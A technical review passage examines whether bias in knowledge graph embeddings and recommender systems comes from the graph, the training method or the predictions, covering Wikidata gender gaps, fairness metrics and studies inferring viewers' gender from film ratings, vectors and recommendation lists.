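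Some recommender systems now also use triples generated by a language model, and there is reason to expect these to be biased. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* describes an experiment in which a language model identified relations better from the names alone than from the sentence with the names hidden, so it was partly relying on who was mentioned. A model that fills in facts about film directors could do the same. In the closest test of this, Schwertmann and colleagues found that systems combining a graph with a language model tended to show more gender bias in predicting occupations than systems using the graph alone, but they tested predictions rather than generated triples. The main studies of whether bias comes from the graph or the embedding used triples from Wikidata, DBpedia or Freebase, so they don't show whether generated triples are more skewed than those people write.

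### Gaps in Wikidata

The newest broad measurements are Kronk's, from an August 2026 snapshot. Among people with a stated gender, 28.7% were women. Women made up 11% of physicists, 0.16% of military commanders and 81% of nurses. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of citizenship statements but have 14% of the world's population. The gaps compound, and women from outside those two regions appeared at about a tenth of the rate that population figures would predict.

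Kronk's snapshot contains 6.5 million people, fewer than the 9.0 million that Radstok and colleagues counted five years earlier, so it cannot be the whole graph. *Quantifying the Gap* (Zhang and Terveen, 2021) reported that 22% of the people in Wikidata were women. Kronk's snapshot is easy to misread as evidence of rapid progress since then, because a fifth of the people in it have no recorded gender. Women make up about 23% of the snapshot when those people are included in the total.

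Zhang and Terveen asked whether Wikidata's editors cause its gender gap or copy it from the world. They took Americans born since 1950 in five academic professions on Wikidata and compared the share of women with the shares in employment statistics and lists of award winners. Wikidata's share was smaller than the share in the employment statistics, but not significantly smaller than the share in the award lists. With only five professions, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Entries in these fields were also of similar quality, averaging 18.4 recorded claims for women and 19.7 for men.

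They found that editors' choices had a clearer effect on which professions Wikidata covers. American football players, 99.8% of them men, were among the five largest professions in every birth cohort. Editors could therefore treat the men and women within each profession equally and still produce a graph dominated by men. An embedding trained on that graph would have detailed data on many men's careers in sport and less data from other fields.

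Gaps by nationality can be larger than gaps by gender. *SQuIREL* (2026), which measures how richly Wikidata describes an entity, compares about 14,500 British and Nigerian writers. The British writers scored higher on all six dimensions. Differences between men and women were smaller and did not always favour men. For example, Nigerian women had slightly better references than Nigerian men. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies of Wikidata's gaps, likewise found that the gender gap takes no consistent form.

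Some gaps have reversed. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study which found that in 2022 female biology professors became more likely than male ones to have a Wikipedia biography. An embedding can reflect such a change only if someone retrains it on newer data. Freebase closed in 2016, so the test sets drawn from it preserve whatever gaps it had then.

### Thirteen countries and regions

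If an embedding copies its graph, places with different records should produce different biases. Das and colleagues seem to offer a test of this, since they ranked occupations separately for 13 countries and regions in their Wikidata extract. By simple counts, the most skewed occupations were much the same almost everywhere, with footballers, soldiers and politicians skewing male and actors, writers, singers and models skewing female. There were some differences, such as "activist", which skewed female in the Middle East but was neutral in the West.

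The rankings from the embeddings varied much more. The United States' list of the twenty most male occupations shared about ten with a typical other place's list under TransE, and about five under ComplEx. Kenya's male list shared only about two occupations with the others under either method. The female lists were more alike, especially with TransE. ComplEx's lists overlapped less than TransE's in 25 of the 26 comparisons, although the paper's abstract describes ComplEx as more robust to the choice of place.

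Das and colleagues attribute the low overlap to social and cultural differences around the world, but these cannot explain the ComplEx results. All 13 places shared one embedding, and with ComplEx the person's vector cancels out of the metric of Fisher and colleagues, so an occupation gets the same score in Kenya as in the United States. The ComplEx lists can differ only because different occupations were available to rank. Kenya had 100 and the United States had 1,886, many of them rare. TransE's scores can vary with the people because Das and colleagues used plain distance, but its lists also depend on which occupations were available.

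The experiment therefore shows that a list of "the most biased occupations" from one place does not apply well to another. It provides little evidence on whether embeddings learn different stereotypes about different countries from the graph. To test that, researchers would have to train a separate embedding for each place and compare the scores of occupations that appear in all of them.

### Tracing bias to single facts

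Du and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in individual triples. For each occupation they took the people who hold it and defined its bias as

B = average prediction error for women − average prediction error for men

A positive value means that the model finds it easier to link men to the occupation. To learn how much one triple contributes to B, a researcher could delete it, retrain the model and measure B again, but Freebase has far too many triples to repeat this for each one. The team instead used an influence function, which estimates the result without retraining:

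change in B ≈ (1/N) × ∇B · H⁻¹∇L

N is the number of triples. The gradient ∇L describes how the triple pulls on the vectors during training. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, measures how firmly all the other triples hold the vectors in place. Multiplying ∇L by the inverse of H therefore gives how far the vectors would move if the triple were removed, and the dot product with ∇B converts that movement into a change in bias.

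The matrix H is very large, so they kept only its diagonal, which for TransE depends on how often each entity occurs. They then tested this approximation by deleting between 500 and 5,000 influential triples at a time and retraining. The estimated and real changes had a correlation above 0.95 for every occupation they tested.

Most of the influential triples stated who holds which job. For "singer", these made up 74% of the top 1% of triples pushing the bias one way and 78% of the top 1% pushing it the other. Triples about women mostly pushed the bias towards female, and triples about men towards male. Triples about people with many recorded connections had almost no influence. Each fact about a poorly documented group could therefore affect the bias more than a fact about a well-documented one.

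These results support the view that the bias comes from the graph. However, the method uses only the diagonal of H, which sets the influence of any triple more than two steps from the occupation to zero, so it could not have found a more distant source of bias.

Counting the men and women in each job is not enough to predict a model's bias. Freebase had 1,342 male animators and 235 female ones, yet the model's bias for "animator" was slightly towards female. For "singer", with a much more even 17,260 men and 13,155 women, it was slightly towards male. A defender of the graph view can reply that the graph also contains other facts about animators, which may explain the result.

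### Does training enlarge the skew?

A model whose probabilities exactly match the skew in a graph can still produce a more skewed list. Suppose that 60% of the women in a graph are nurses and 40% are doctors, that these percentages are reversed for the men, and that nothing else in the graph helps predict a person's profession. A perfectly calibrated model gives every woman a 60% chance of being a nurse. If a program then fills in each missing profession with the most likely answer, it records all of those women as nurses and all of those men as doctors. The extra skew comes from keeping only the top answer. A recommender also keeps only the top results when it shows the ten films with the highest scores.

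The amplification that Bourli measured in Wikidata fits this pattern, since the surplus of women in female occupations was large in the top ten and almost gone in the top hundred. Each top-ten figure also averages only five occupations, or 50 people, so chance alone could easily move it by 7 points if about half of them were expected to be women. TransE's surplus of 16 points is probably more than noise, but the 6-point shortfall of men with TransH may not be. Amplification was impossible for some groups, such as the most African American occupations in the Freebase extract, where everyone expected in the top results was already African American.

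For each occupation, Bourli also compared the gap between the shares of men and women who hold it with the size of its projection onto the line between male and female. With TransH, the two correlated at 0.86 for male occupations and 0.87 for female ones. With TransE, the correlations were −0.14 and −0.07, although 75% of the male occupations and 98% of the female ones stayed on the same side. TransE therefore mostly preserved the direction of the bias but not its relative size. Bourli attributes this to TransE's difficulty with relations that link one entity to many others.

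Artificial graphs make a cleaner test because the experimenter knows everything in them. Bourli generated graphs with 100,000 people and 200 occupations, where each job in a "male" occupation had an 80% chance of going to a man and each job in a "female" occupation had the same chance of going to a woman. In graphs with equal numbers of men and women, TransE tended to put more men than expected at the top of the most male occupations and more women than expected at the top of the most female ones, but TransH did not. Since both methods learned from the same graphs, this difference must come from the training methods.

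When 70% of the people were men, TransE predicted more men than expected, even in many of the female occupations. This error favours the larger group regardless of the stereotype, which matters for Wikidata because a large majority of the people in it are men.

*The Lifecycle of "Facts"* treats amplification as established and cites a 2020 conference paper by Bourli and Evaggelia Pitoura, who supervised the thesis. It describes this paper as the only work it reviewed that compared a model's bias with the frequencies in the graph. The fuller results in the thesis support the narrower conclusion that the graph determines the direction of most biases, while the method and the length of the list affect whether they grow.

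### Facts that nobody can rebalance

Adding missing people, the obvious remedy for a biased graph, does not work for US presidents because there are no women to add. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* points out that a list of the presidents is accurate, but a model that infers from it that a woman cannot become president is wrong about US law.

The bias in this example plainly comes from the data, so the objection is more about the remedy than the cause. It counts against the idea that careful data preparation is enough. The same list is suitable for looking up who was president in 1950 but not for estimating who could be president in 2050, so whether a graph is representative depends on the question. Radstok and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. They could draw on all of DBpedia, but women were still only 14% of the sports managers in their balanced extract.

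One way round this is to add fictional people to the graph, which could be done in a private training copy so that the public graph stays accurate. Du and colleagues tried adding them to Freebase, giving each invented person only a gender and an occupation, and added enough to halve the gap between the numbers of men and women. The bias for "physicist" fell by about 90%, from 0.0216 to 0.0022. The bias for "nurse" fell by only 7%, even though their rule would have added about 215 men to the 36 already there.

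## The view that bias should be judged by predictions

An embedding affects people only when a program uses it, such as to fill in a missing profession or rank films. Some researchers therefore test the program's answers directly and treat the vectors and the graph as possible causes. A gender association in the vectors may not change any answer. In the toy embedding, moving Ann's vector slightly towards "male" changes her scores so little that a program would still record her as a nurse.

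Testing a model's predictions is also practical because the same test works for TransE, models with other score functions, and systems that include a language model, even though their internal numbers have no common scale.

### Whether biased vectors produce biased answers

The best evidence for this view comes from word embeddings. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained word vectors with word2vec and fastText, then altered them to be more or less biased. For each version, they recorded the WEAT score and how much the performance of programs using the vectors differed between groups. The programs did coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

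In most conditions, WEAT scores had either no correlation or a negative correlation with measured harm, so WEAT did not reliably predict it. The clearest exception was coreference with word2vec, where the correlation was moderate and positive, but it disappeared with fastText. The team advised researchers to test applications directly.

Later work qualified this result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with word lists from the application's own test data, so that both measurements concerned the same bias. It concluded that vector measures are trustworthy in some settings but not others. For language models, *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, with weak correlations in some studies of fine-tuned models and stronger ones in some studies that used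 prompts.

None of these experiments used knowledge graphs, where bias in the vectors may be more closely connected to bias in the predictions. A word vector usually passes through another trained network before it affects an answer, whereas TransE calculates its answer from the vectors with one short formula.

### Demographic parity and predictive parity

Researchers who test answers still have to decide what a fair answer is. Demographic parity requires a model to predict a profession equally often for each group. Predictive parity requires those predictions to be correct equally often. For engineers, the two conditions are:

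P(predicted engineer | man) = P(predicted engineer | woman)

P(engineer | man predicted to be one) = P(engineer | woman predicted to be one)

Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are engineers. The table compares three models. Precision is the share of people named as engineers who actually are, and recall is the share of all engineers whom the model names. Model B's figures are the best it could achieve.

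| Model | Men named (correct) | Women named (correct) | Parity gap | Precision, men / women | Recall, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 (27) | 10 (9) | 20 points | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| B | 20 (20) | 20 (10) | 0 | 100% / 50% | 67% / 100% |
| C | 10 (9) | 10 (9) | 0 | 90% / 90% | 30% / 90% |

Model A satisfies predictive parity but has a demographic parity gap of 20 points. Model B closes the gap by naming 20 people of each gender, but at most half of the women it names can be engineers. Model C satisfies both conditions, at the cost of missing 21 of the 30 male engineers. This cost is unavoidable because, within each group,

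share named × precision = share who are engineers × recall

Engineers are three times as common among the men, so if the left side is the same for men and women, recall has to be three times as high for women.

Demographic parity also reduces accuracy. Model A makes 8 mistakes about the 200 people, and any model that names equal numbers of men and women must make at least 20. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that whenever a trait is more common in one group, demographic parity forces errors in proportion to the difference.

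Model A has both predictive parity and equal recall, although Schwertmann and colleagues write that the two cannot both hold in realistic cases. The theorem they cite also requires equal false positive rates, which model A does not have. Among people who are not engineers, it labels 4.3% of the men and 1.1% of the women as engineers.

The choice between the two conditions depends partly on how much one trusts the graph, because predictive parity uses the graph to decide which predictions are correct. If the graph lacked the professions of three of the nine women engineers whom model A names, those predictions would count as errors and the measured precision for women would fall to 60%. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it ignores the recorded professions, but for the same reason a model could satisfy it by guessing at random.

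Neither condition depends on the order of a list, which matters for recommendations. A list of ten names with the five women at the bottom has the same share of women as one that alternates women and men. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) uses a measure that compares the mix of groups at every depth of a ranking with the mix in the graph and gives the top positions the most weight. A score of 0 means a perfect match. On a credit network with age as the sensitive attribute, methods designed to produce fair vectors did not guarantee a fair list. Two scored 0.80 and 0.67, although a third scored 0.06. Reordering the predictions themselves scored 0.01, with no loss of precision in the top 1,000. But the measure's target is the graph's mix, so it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the graph is the source of the bias.

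### Scanning a graph for biased relations

Most studies of bias in knowledge graphs begin by choosing an attribute, usually gender. Keidar and colleagues instead wanted a program to search for biased relations, since a person's given name or postal code might matter as much as an attribute researchers already suspect.

Their program trains a classifier to predict people's professions from their vectors in a finished embedding. Then, for each value of the other relations, such as French nationality, it compares the people who have that value with everyone else. It averages the results over all the values of a relation and gives the user a table of scores. The user decides which relations need attention.

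The table reports three measures. The first adds up the demographic parity gaps over all professions, so it runs from 0 to 2. Half of that sum is the share of one group's predictions that would have to change to match the other group's. The second does the same for predictive parity, though the paper's formula compares recall rather than precision. The third is the nudge metric of Fisher and colleagues, which doesn't need a classifier.

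The team tested four embedding methods (TransE, ComplEx, DistMult and RotatE) on an extract of Freebase. These are the scores for the extract's three most common relations, with the first two measures given as ranges across the four methods.

| Relation | Demographic parity | Predictive parity | Nudge, TransE | Nudge, ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.13–0.19 | 0.01–0.04 | 1.566 | 0.047 |
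| Languages | 0.19–0.23 | 0 | 0.824 | 0.293 |
| Nationality | 0.28–0.36 | 0.22–0.37 | 0.724 | 0.289 |

Keidar and colleagues single out nationality for investigation because it scores highest with every embedding, but it does so only on the first two measures. On the nudge metric, gender scores highest with TransE and DistMult, and languages with ComplEx and RotatE. Gender looks like the least biased relation by demographic parity but the most biased by the nudge metric with TransE.

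The classifier is coarse, which may explain part of this disagreement. It distinguishes only the five most common professions and puts the rest in "other", so it cannot detect a gender difference between two rarer jobs. It is also right only about half the time.

The high scores for nationality may be partly noise. The program keeps any value that occurs at least ten times in the test data. If half of all predictions fell into one category and a tenth into each of the other five, ten people chosen at random would differ from everyone else by about 0.47 on average, which is more than any nationality score. Gender has two large groups, so its scores contain much less of this noise.

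On Wikidata5m, a larger extract from Wikidata, the highest demographic parity scores were for the position a person plays on a team (1.11 to 1.26) and for sport (0.64 to 0.78). Both practically describe a job, and the team noted that a user might reasonably choose not to debias them. They considered given name (0.51 to 0.63) a better candidate for debiasing, since a name should not normally affect someone's occupation. As Schwertmann and colleagues later pointed out, Wikidata5m leaves out the gender relation, so the scan could not have flagged gender, and given name may have scored highly partly because it indicates gender.

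The demographic parity scores were similar across all four embeddings, so Keidar and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from the graph or the classifier. This modestly supports the view that the graph is responsible, although a different classifier might have given different scores.

### Adding a language model

Schwertmann and colleagues built a dataset, HumanW5M-3Mil, by adding gender to the facts about people in Wikidata5m. It has 3.1 million facts about 1.27 million people. They compared TransE, DistMult and RotatE with two versions of SimKGC, which uses a language model to process text about each entity. For people, the text is the opening section of their Wikipedia article.

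They took each model's top-ranked answer as its prediction and sorted the answers into eight common occupations and "other". The test included 1,020 facts about the occupations of people whose gender was known, 85% of whom were men. The table gives averages over the nine categories.

| Model | Women among people predicted | Precision, men / women | Recall, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 24% | 4.3% / 4.2% | 9% / 5% |
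| DistMult | 26% | 4.3% / 4.7% | 10.9% / 10.8% |
| RotatE | 34% | 4.1% / 4.4% | 8% / 5% |
| SimKGC, version 1 | 21% | 49% / 45% | 32% / 41% |
| SimKGC, version 2 | 23% | 51% / 49% | 31% / 43% |

The gaps between men and women are generally larger for SimKGC, and the researchers concluded that adding a language model increases bias. They also noted that the embeddings' precision and recall were very low, which undermines the comparison more than they acknowledge. A program that put everyone in "other", the category for occupations outside the eight common ones, would have an average precision of 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women, exactly DistMult's figures, and a recall of 11.1% for both. DistMult apparently put almost everyone in that category too, so its results were similar for men and women because its predictions contained almost no information about the occupations of either.

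SimKGC's much higher precision is less impressive than it looks, because the opening of a Wikipedia article usually states the person's occupation. Its recall was higher for women than for men, even though the data contained far fewer women. But the test included only one female footballer, and because every category has equal weight, a correct answer about her adds 11 points to the women's average. That is about as much as the whole gap in recall, which was 9 points for one version and 12 for the other.

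A larger gap in the demographic parity result does not mean more bias. Schwertmann and colleagues calculated the shares of men and women among the people given each occupation, whereas demographic parity compares the share of all men given the occupation with the share of all women. In a test set with 85% men, a model that gave an occupation to the same share of men as women would have a gap of 70 points on their measure. The average gap in the data is 67 points. SimKGC's gaps were 57 and 54 points, and the embeddings' ranged from 32 to 51, so every model named relatively more women than the data would suggest.

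In *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, Das, Soni and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with more accurate models. They hid half of the recorded occupations of people from 21 countries and regions, trained embeddings on the remaining facts, and then trained a classifier to separate true occupations from false ones. With TransE, average recall was 90% for men and 86% for women. The gap was 1 point with DistMult and 9 points with GeKC, a newer method. Gaps for individual occupations varied more. In France, Germany and Spain, for example, recall for engineers and professors was higher for men. But the study included any occupation with at least two men and two women in a given place, so some of these results may depend on a few people.

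### A benchmark from 2025

A graph neural network represents each person by combining their attributes with those of the people connected to them. Researchers had developed many methods to make these models fairer, but had tested them mostly on social networks and artificial graphs. In *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, Sasaki (2025) tested them on graphs from YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, each with up to 1.1 million people connected by family ties and similar relationships. For YAGO and DBpedia, the models predicted whether someone worked in politics or academia rather than the arts, and for Wikidata, whether someone was a politician.

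On all three knowledge graphs, the more accurate models tended to be less fair. The correlation between accuracy and the gap in recall ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with −0.52 to 0.62 on the six other graphs. The pattern was similar for demographic parity. With Wikidata, a standard network was 67.1% accurate and had a parity gap of 2.0 points between men and women. FairSIN, one of the methods meant to improve fairness, was 73.0% accurate and had a gap of 21.1 points.

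The composition of the Wikidata sample explains much of this. About 77% of its men and 21% of its women are politicians, so even a perfect model would have a parity gap of 56 points. A model that called everyone a politician would have a gap of zero and an accuracy of about 67%. FairGNN, the fairest method in the standard setting, had a gap of 0.2 points and an accuracy of 66.5%, so it was no more accurate than a model that called everyone a politician.

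The results on YAGO, where the sensitive attribute was nationality, provide better evidence for testing predictions. The shares of Western and non-Western people in politics or academia differed by only 2 percentage points, so someone who checked only the graph would have expected almost no bias. But the standard network's predictions for the two groups differed by 24 points. Its accuracy was 70%, compared with 52% from always giving the more common answer. FairDrop, which removes some of the connections before training, reduced the gap to 12.5 points but lowered accuracy to 62%.

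These networks differ from TransE and ComplEx, so the gaps may not be the same size in those models. But the benchmark changes how to read the earlier studies. A small parity gap means little unless the model is more accurate than a trivial one, and a single training run is weak evidence. The rule for when to stop training accounted for about 47% of the variation in the parity gap on knowledge graphs and 15% on social networks.

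### Tasks that nobody tested

The main objection to testing predictions is that each test covers only one task, but people reuse the same vectors for other tasks. Keidar and colleagues, for example, downloaded ready-made vectors for Wikidata5m and used them to predict professions. A company might test its viewer vectors on film recommendations and later use them to choose who sees a job advertisement. If the vectors themselves were fair, the argument goes, every later use would be fair too. Lechner and colleagues quote an influential early statement of this hope, that a fair representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

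They prove that no useful representation can do this. If a program doesn't give everyone the same answer, then someone in one group gets a yes and someone in the other gets a no. In a population made up of people like these two, the demographic parity gap is 100 percentage points. Vectors that allow any distinction between people therefore allow a program that is unfair for some population.

A second proof keeps the population fixed and requires equal error rates between groups. Suppose a set of vectors allows perfect predictions of who is an engineer and who is a nurse. Someone could then use the nurse predictions to predict who is an engineer, or the reverse. Lechner and colleagues show that the error rates cannot be equal between the groups in both cases unless each profession is equally common in both groups.

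*Fair Representation* (2021) shows that vectors can fully satisfy seven definitions of group fairness when those definitions don't conflict, and approximately satisfy them when they do. Lechner and colleagues attribute positive results like this to the assumption that the designer already knows the population on which fairness will be judged. A company cannot make that assumption when it reuses its vectors for a new group of customers.

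The proofs concern the worst case, and an ordinary change of task or population may do far less damage. They also apply to tests of predictions, since a program that passes on one population can fail on the next. Each new use therefore needs its own test, which the publisher of a set of vectors cannot run. Some harms also involve no biased prediction. A film service could give men and women equally good recommendations while storing vectors from which an employee or a hacker could work out a viewer's gender.

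## How much film ratings reveal about the viewer

A recommender can store information about its viewers' genders even if nobody supplied it, because men and women on average watch different films. Researchers have tested this by trying to guess viewers' genders from their vectors, ratings or recommended films. The guesses are better than chance but often wrong. It is harder to say whether this makes a recommender biased, because the vectors also record each viewer's taste.

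### Guessing from the vectors

In *EXTRACT*, Guo and colleagues trained vectors on the MovieLens 1M ratings alone, then tried to recover the viewers' details from those vectors. They used a logistic classifier, which multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds the results and predicts "woman" if the total passes a threshold. They set the weights using 80% of the viewers and tested them on the other 20%. There were equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right half the time.

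The classifier was right about gender 73% of the time, compared with 50% when it used untrained random vectors. It was right about occupation 59% of the time. For age, it was right for 72% of younger viewers and 68% of older ones.

Sampling error is too small to explain the result for gender. MovieLens 1M has 1,709 women, so a balanced test would include up to about 680 people, and chance would rarely move the accuracy by more than 4 points. The result for occupation is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which occupations the classifier had to tell apart.

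An accuracy of 73% on a balanced sample would be less impressive on the real audience, which is 72% men. If the classifier were equally accurate for both genders, it would label about 2,400 of the 6,040 viewers as women, and nearly half of those would be men. The vector would therefore provide some evidence of a particular viewer's gender, but not enough to be confident.

### Correlating vectors with demographics

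The classifier tests one attribute at a time. Guo and colleagues also used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares the vectors with all the attributes together. It starts with two tables that have one row per viewer. Table A has a column for each attribute, such as "female" or "aged 25–34", containing 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. Table U contains the viewers' vectors. CCA gives every column a weight, adds up each viewer's weighted numbers in each table, and finds the weights that make the two totals correlate most strongly:

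ρ = max corr(A·a, U·u)

The two sets of weights are a and u. If a were 1 for "female" and 0 for everything else, ρ would measure how closely the best weighted sum of the vector's numbers follows gender. CCA first finds the strongest correlation, then searches for others that are independent of it.

CCA has so many weights to adjust that it finds some correlation even between unrelated tables. The team therefore shuffled the attributes among the viewers 100 times and repeated the analysis each time. The correlation was higher in the real data than in all 100 shuffled versions, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

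Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, ran the same test on TransE vectors of 50 numbers, trained on the same ratings. The strongest correlations were about three times as high as those in shuffled data. The highest correlation between unrelated tables of this size should be about 0.12, so the highest in the real data was probably a little under 0.4, a clear but moderate link.

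They also compared vectors from early and late in training. The correlation was about 1.5 times as high after 300 passes through the data as after five, so the vectors held more information about who the viewers were as the model learned to predict ratings.

### Adding gender to age

The third test in *EXTRACT* asks whether a viewer's vector is roughly the sum of a vector for gender and a vector for age. If it is, the difference between men and women should be the same at every age. The team looked for the attribute vectors X that come closest to solving

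A X = U

They sorted the viewers into 14 groups (two genders by seven age bands), averaged the vectors in each, and ran this test on the averages rather than on individual viewers. The table compares the results with those from 100 random shuffles of the groups' attributes.

| Measure | Real data | Shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| Error (lower is better) | 0.47 | 1.11–2.11 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.8% | 96.5–99.0% |
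| Sums closest to the right group | 79% | 0–14% |

The cosine similarity was 99.8%, but shuffled data reached 99.0%. The 14 averages evidently point in nearly the same direction, so even the wrong combination of gender and age gives a vector close to the right one. The other two measures are better evidence. The error was less than half that of the best shuffle, and the sums matched 11 of the 14 groups correctly, compared with at most two for shuffled data.

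The groups have a mean size of about 430 people, so averaging also shrinks random variation between viewers by a factor of about 20. A small difference between men and women can then stand out even if it accounts for little of any one person's vector. Guo and colleagues conclude that a sum of demographic vectors can approximate a user's vector, but their test shows this only for group averages.

The result was much weaker when the team added occupation and split the viewers into 241 groups of about 25 people. The error was only 5% lower than in the best shuffle, and the sums matched the right group 23% of the time, compared with at most 8% for shuffled data. Occupation may not combine neatly with gender and age, but smaller groups also leave more individual variation in the averages.

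In a 2025 study, Guo and colleagues used a stricter version of the test. They left out one of the 14 groups, calculated the gender and age vectors from the other 13, and used them to predict the missing group's average. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the actual averages, and 94% were closest to the right group. This rules out the possibility that the equation fits only because it has many adjustable numbers. They report that the pattern extends to new users, but there too they predicted only averages.

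### Guessing from the ratings themselves

Vectors trained only on ratings cannot contain more information about gender than the ratings do. In *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured this information by using classifiers to predict gender from the MovieLens 1M ratings. The classifiers were 80% accurate. In one test, logistic regression was right for 79% of the men and 81% of the women, so its accuracy did not depend on the data containing more men. They report that a 2012 study by Weinsberg and colleagues also reached 80%.

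This is higher than the 73% in *EXTRACT*, which suggests that turning ratings into vectors loses some of the information about gender. The comparison is not exact, because Roy and colleagues had more viewers to train on, but it does not support the idea that the embedding creates the leak.

To find out whether gender stereotypes explain it, they also surveyed 630 people, mostly students and teachers, about how much they liked 21 genres. Compared with people who did not like action films at all, those who liked them a lot had 5.4 times the odds of being men, with the other genres held constant. For war films, the odds were 4.9 times as high. People who liked family films a lot had 6.7 times the odds of being women, and those who liked romance a lot had 2.5 times the odds. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for action films that runs from 2.1 to 14.2.

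Respondents to the survey reported their own tastes, not what they thought men or women liked. The survey therefore measured an average difference between the genders, which is one part of a stereotype.

For each viewer in MovieLens 1M, the team then counted the films in the "male" and "female" genres and gave the counts to the classifiers along with the ratings. Accuracy rose from 80% to 81% or 82%. On ratings from Yahoo's film site, it rose from about 75% to 78%. The team took the improvement as evidence of stereotypes in the data. However, the ratings do not include genre, so the counts gave the classifiers new information. Counts based on any other grouping of genres might have helped too.

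The estimate that 74.5% of MovieLens viewers follow the stereotypes is even less informative. A man counts as following them unless he rated more films in female genres than in male ones, and a woman counts unless she rated more in male genres. The male list has six genres, including action and comedy, and the female list has four. If every viewer had rated more films in male genres, 72% would still have counted as following the stereotypes, because all the men would have counted and none of the women. For Yahoo, the estimate is 72.5%, and the same assumption gives 71%.

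### Guessing from the recommended films

Outsiders rarely see a company's vectors or a viewer's full ratings, but they may see the recommendations, for instance in a shared screenshot. Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tested whether someone who sees only a list of recommended films can guess the viewer's gender. The datasets were Yahoo Movies, with about 7,000 users, and MovieLens 100K (a smaller relative of MovieLens 1M), with about 1,000 users. The paper also treats birth year and occupation as sensitive but reports results only for gender.

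The recommender used RotatE, an embedding method that treats each relation as a rotation. A second, smaller RotatE model served as the attacker, using a user's five or ten recommended films to rank "male" against "female". Hayder hid the genders of a random 10% of users and tested the attacker on those users. It is unclear from the paper whether the recommender had access to the other users' genders, so the test does not clearly show how much a system that never receives them would reveal.

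With ten recommended films, the attacker guessed gender correctly for 71% of users in both datasets. With five, accuracy was 70% for Yahoo and 63% for MovieLens. When the lists contained only random films, accuracy fell to between 51% and 53%, so the recommendations contained information about gender.

The attack would still be of little practical use on Yahoo. About 71% of the users in the Yahoo data that Roy and colleagues analysed were men, so guessing "man" every time would have worked as well without any film data. An attacker who combined the list with this knowledge might beat 71%, but the paper did not test this.

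As a defence, Hayder replaced some of the recommended films with random ones. The table gives the results for lists of ten. Quality is the sum of the recommender's own scores for the films on the altered list, divided by the sum for the original list.

| Random films out of ten | Yahoo: correct guesses | Yahoo: quality | MovieLens: correct guesses | MovieLens: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 1.00 | 71% | 1.00 |
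| 3 | 69% | 0.81 | 65% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.68 | 60% | 0.77 |
| 7 | 66% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 51% | 0.34 | 52% | 0.52 |

The quality scores understate how much the defence harms the recommendations, because even an entirely random list scores 0.34 or 0.52. Replacing half the films loses about half of the recommender's improvement over a random list. On Yahoo, this cuts the attacker's 20-point advantage over random lists by only 3 points. On MovieLens, it cuts a 19-point advantage by 11, although results varied by 3 or 4 points between runs. A few well-chosen films are apparently enough to suggest a Yahoo user's gender. Also shuffling the order of the films made little further difference on Yahoo.

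Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, gave the attacker more help. Their attacker tries several recommenders and picks the one whose lists overlap most with the real lists. The attacker then adds similar films to each viewer's list, using a language model to compare titles, and trains a classifier that weights list positions differently. On MovieLens 1M, their best results were 76.4% for gender, 46.5% for age (seven bands) and 21.4% for occupation (21 codes).

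Always guessing the most common answer would be right for about 72% of viewers on gender, 35% on age and 13% on occupation. This is a better comparison than random guessing, which would be right 14% of the time for age and 5% for occupation. If the test users had the same mix as the full dataset, the attack beat the most common answer by about 4 percentage points on gender, 12 on age and 9 on occupation. Age may therefore be more exposed than gender, even though most of the research concentrates on gender.

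### When the recommender is told the viewer's gender

A company that knows its users' genders can compare a model that uses them with one that doesn't. *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation* (Beattie, Corpus and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison for a podcast recommender at Spotify. The recommender is a neural network rather than a knowledge graph embedding, but it also gives each user and podcast a vector. The paper uses the term "attribute association bias" when these vectors become associated with a sensitive attribute.

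The test covered 19,000 users, half of them women. When the model received each user's gender, a linear classifier could recover it from the user's vector 99% of the time. Retraining the model without gender lowered the accuracy to 82%, which removed about a third of the classifier's advantage over chance. Some of the remaining signal may have come from other user details in the training data rather than from listening.

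The team could also guess a listener's gender 83% of the time from the average of the vectors for their top three podcasts, whether or not the model had been given listeners' genders. A film recommender that stores no viewer vectors could have the same weakness, because anyone with the film vectors and a viewer's favourites could compute an average. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) shows a different risk, that someone who obtains the vectors a language model has produced for a set of items can often work out which items they are, and that this can help to identify the user.

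To measure the association between a podcast and gender, Beattie and colleagues adapted WEAT, a test for word embeddings, by replacing its female and male words with female and male users. True crime podcasts were more associated with female users, and sports podcasts with male users. When gender was left out of the training data, the total gap between the two genres shrank by 22%. But the scores also became less spread out, and the gap hardly changed relative to that spread (1.81 before and 1.78 after).

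The associations largely matched the real audiences. When women made up more than 70% of a podcast's listeners, the classifier labelled its vector "female" over 95% of the time. The vectors therefore captured who listened to what, which is much of the information a recommender needs.

### Bias, privacy or taste

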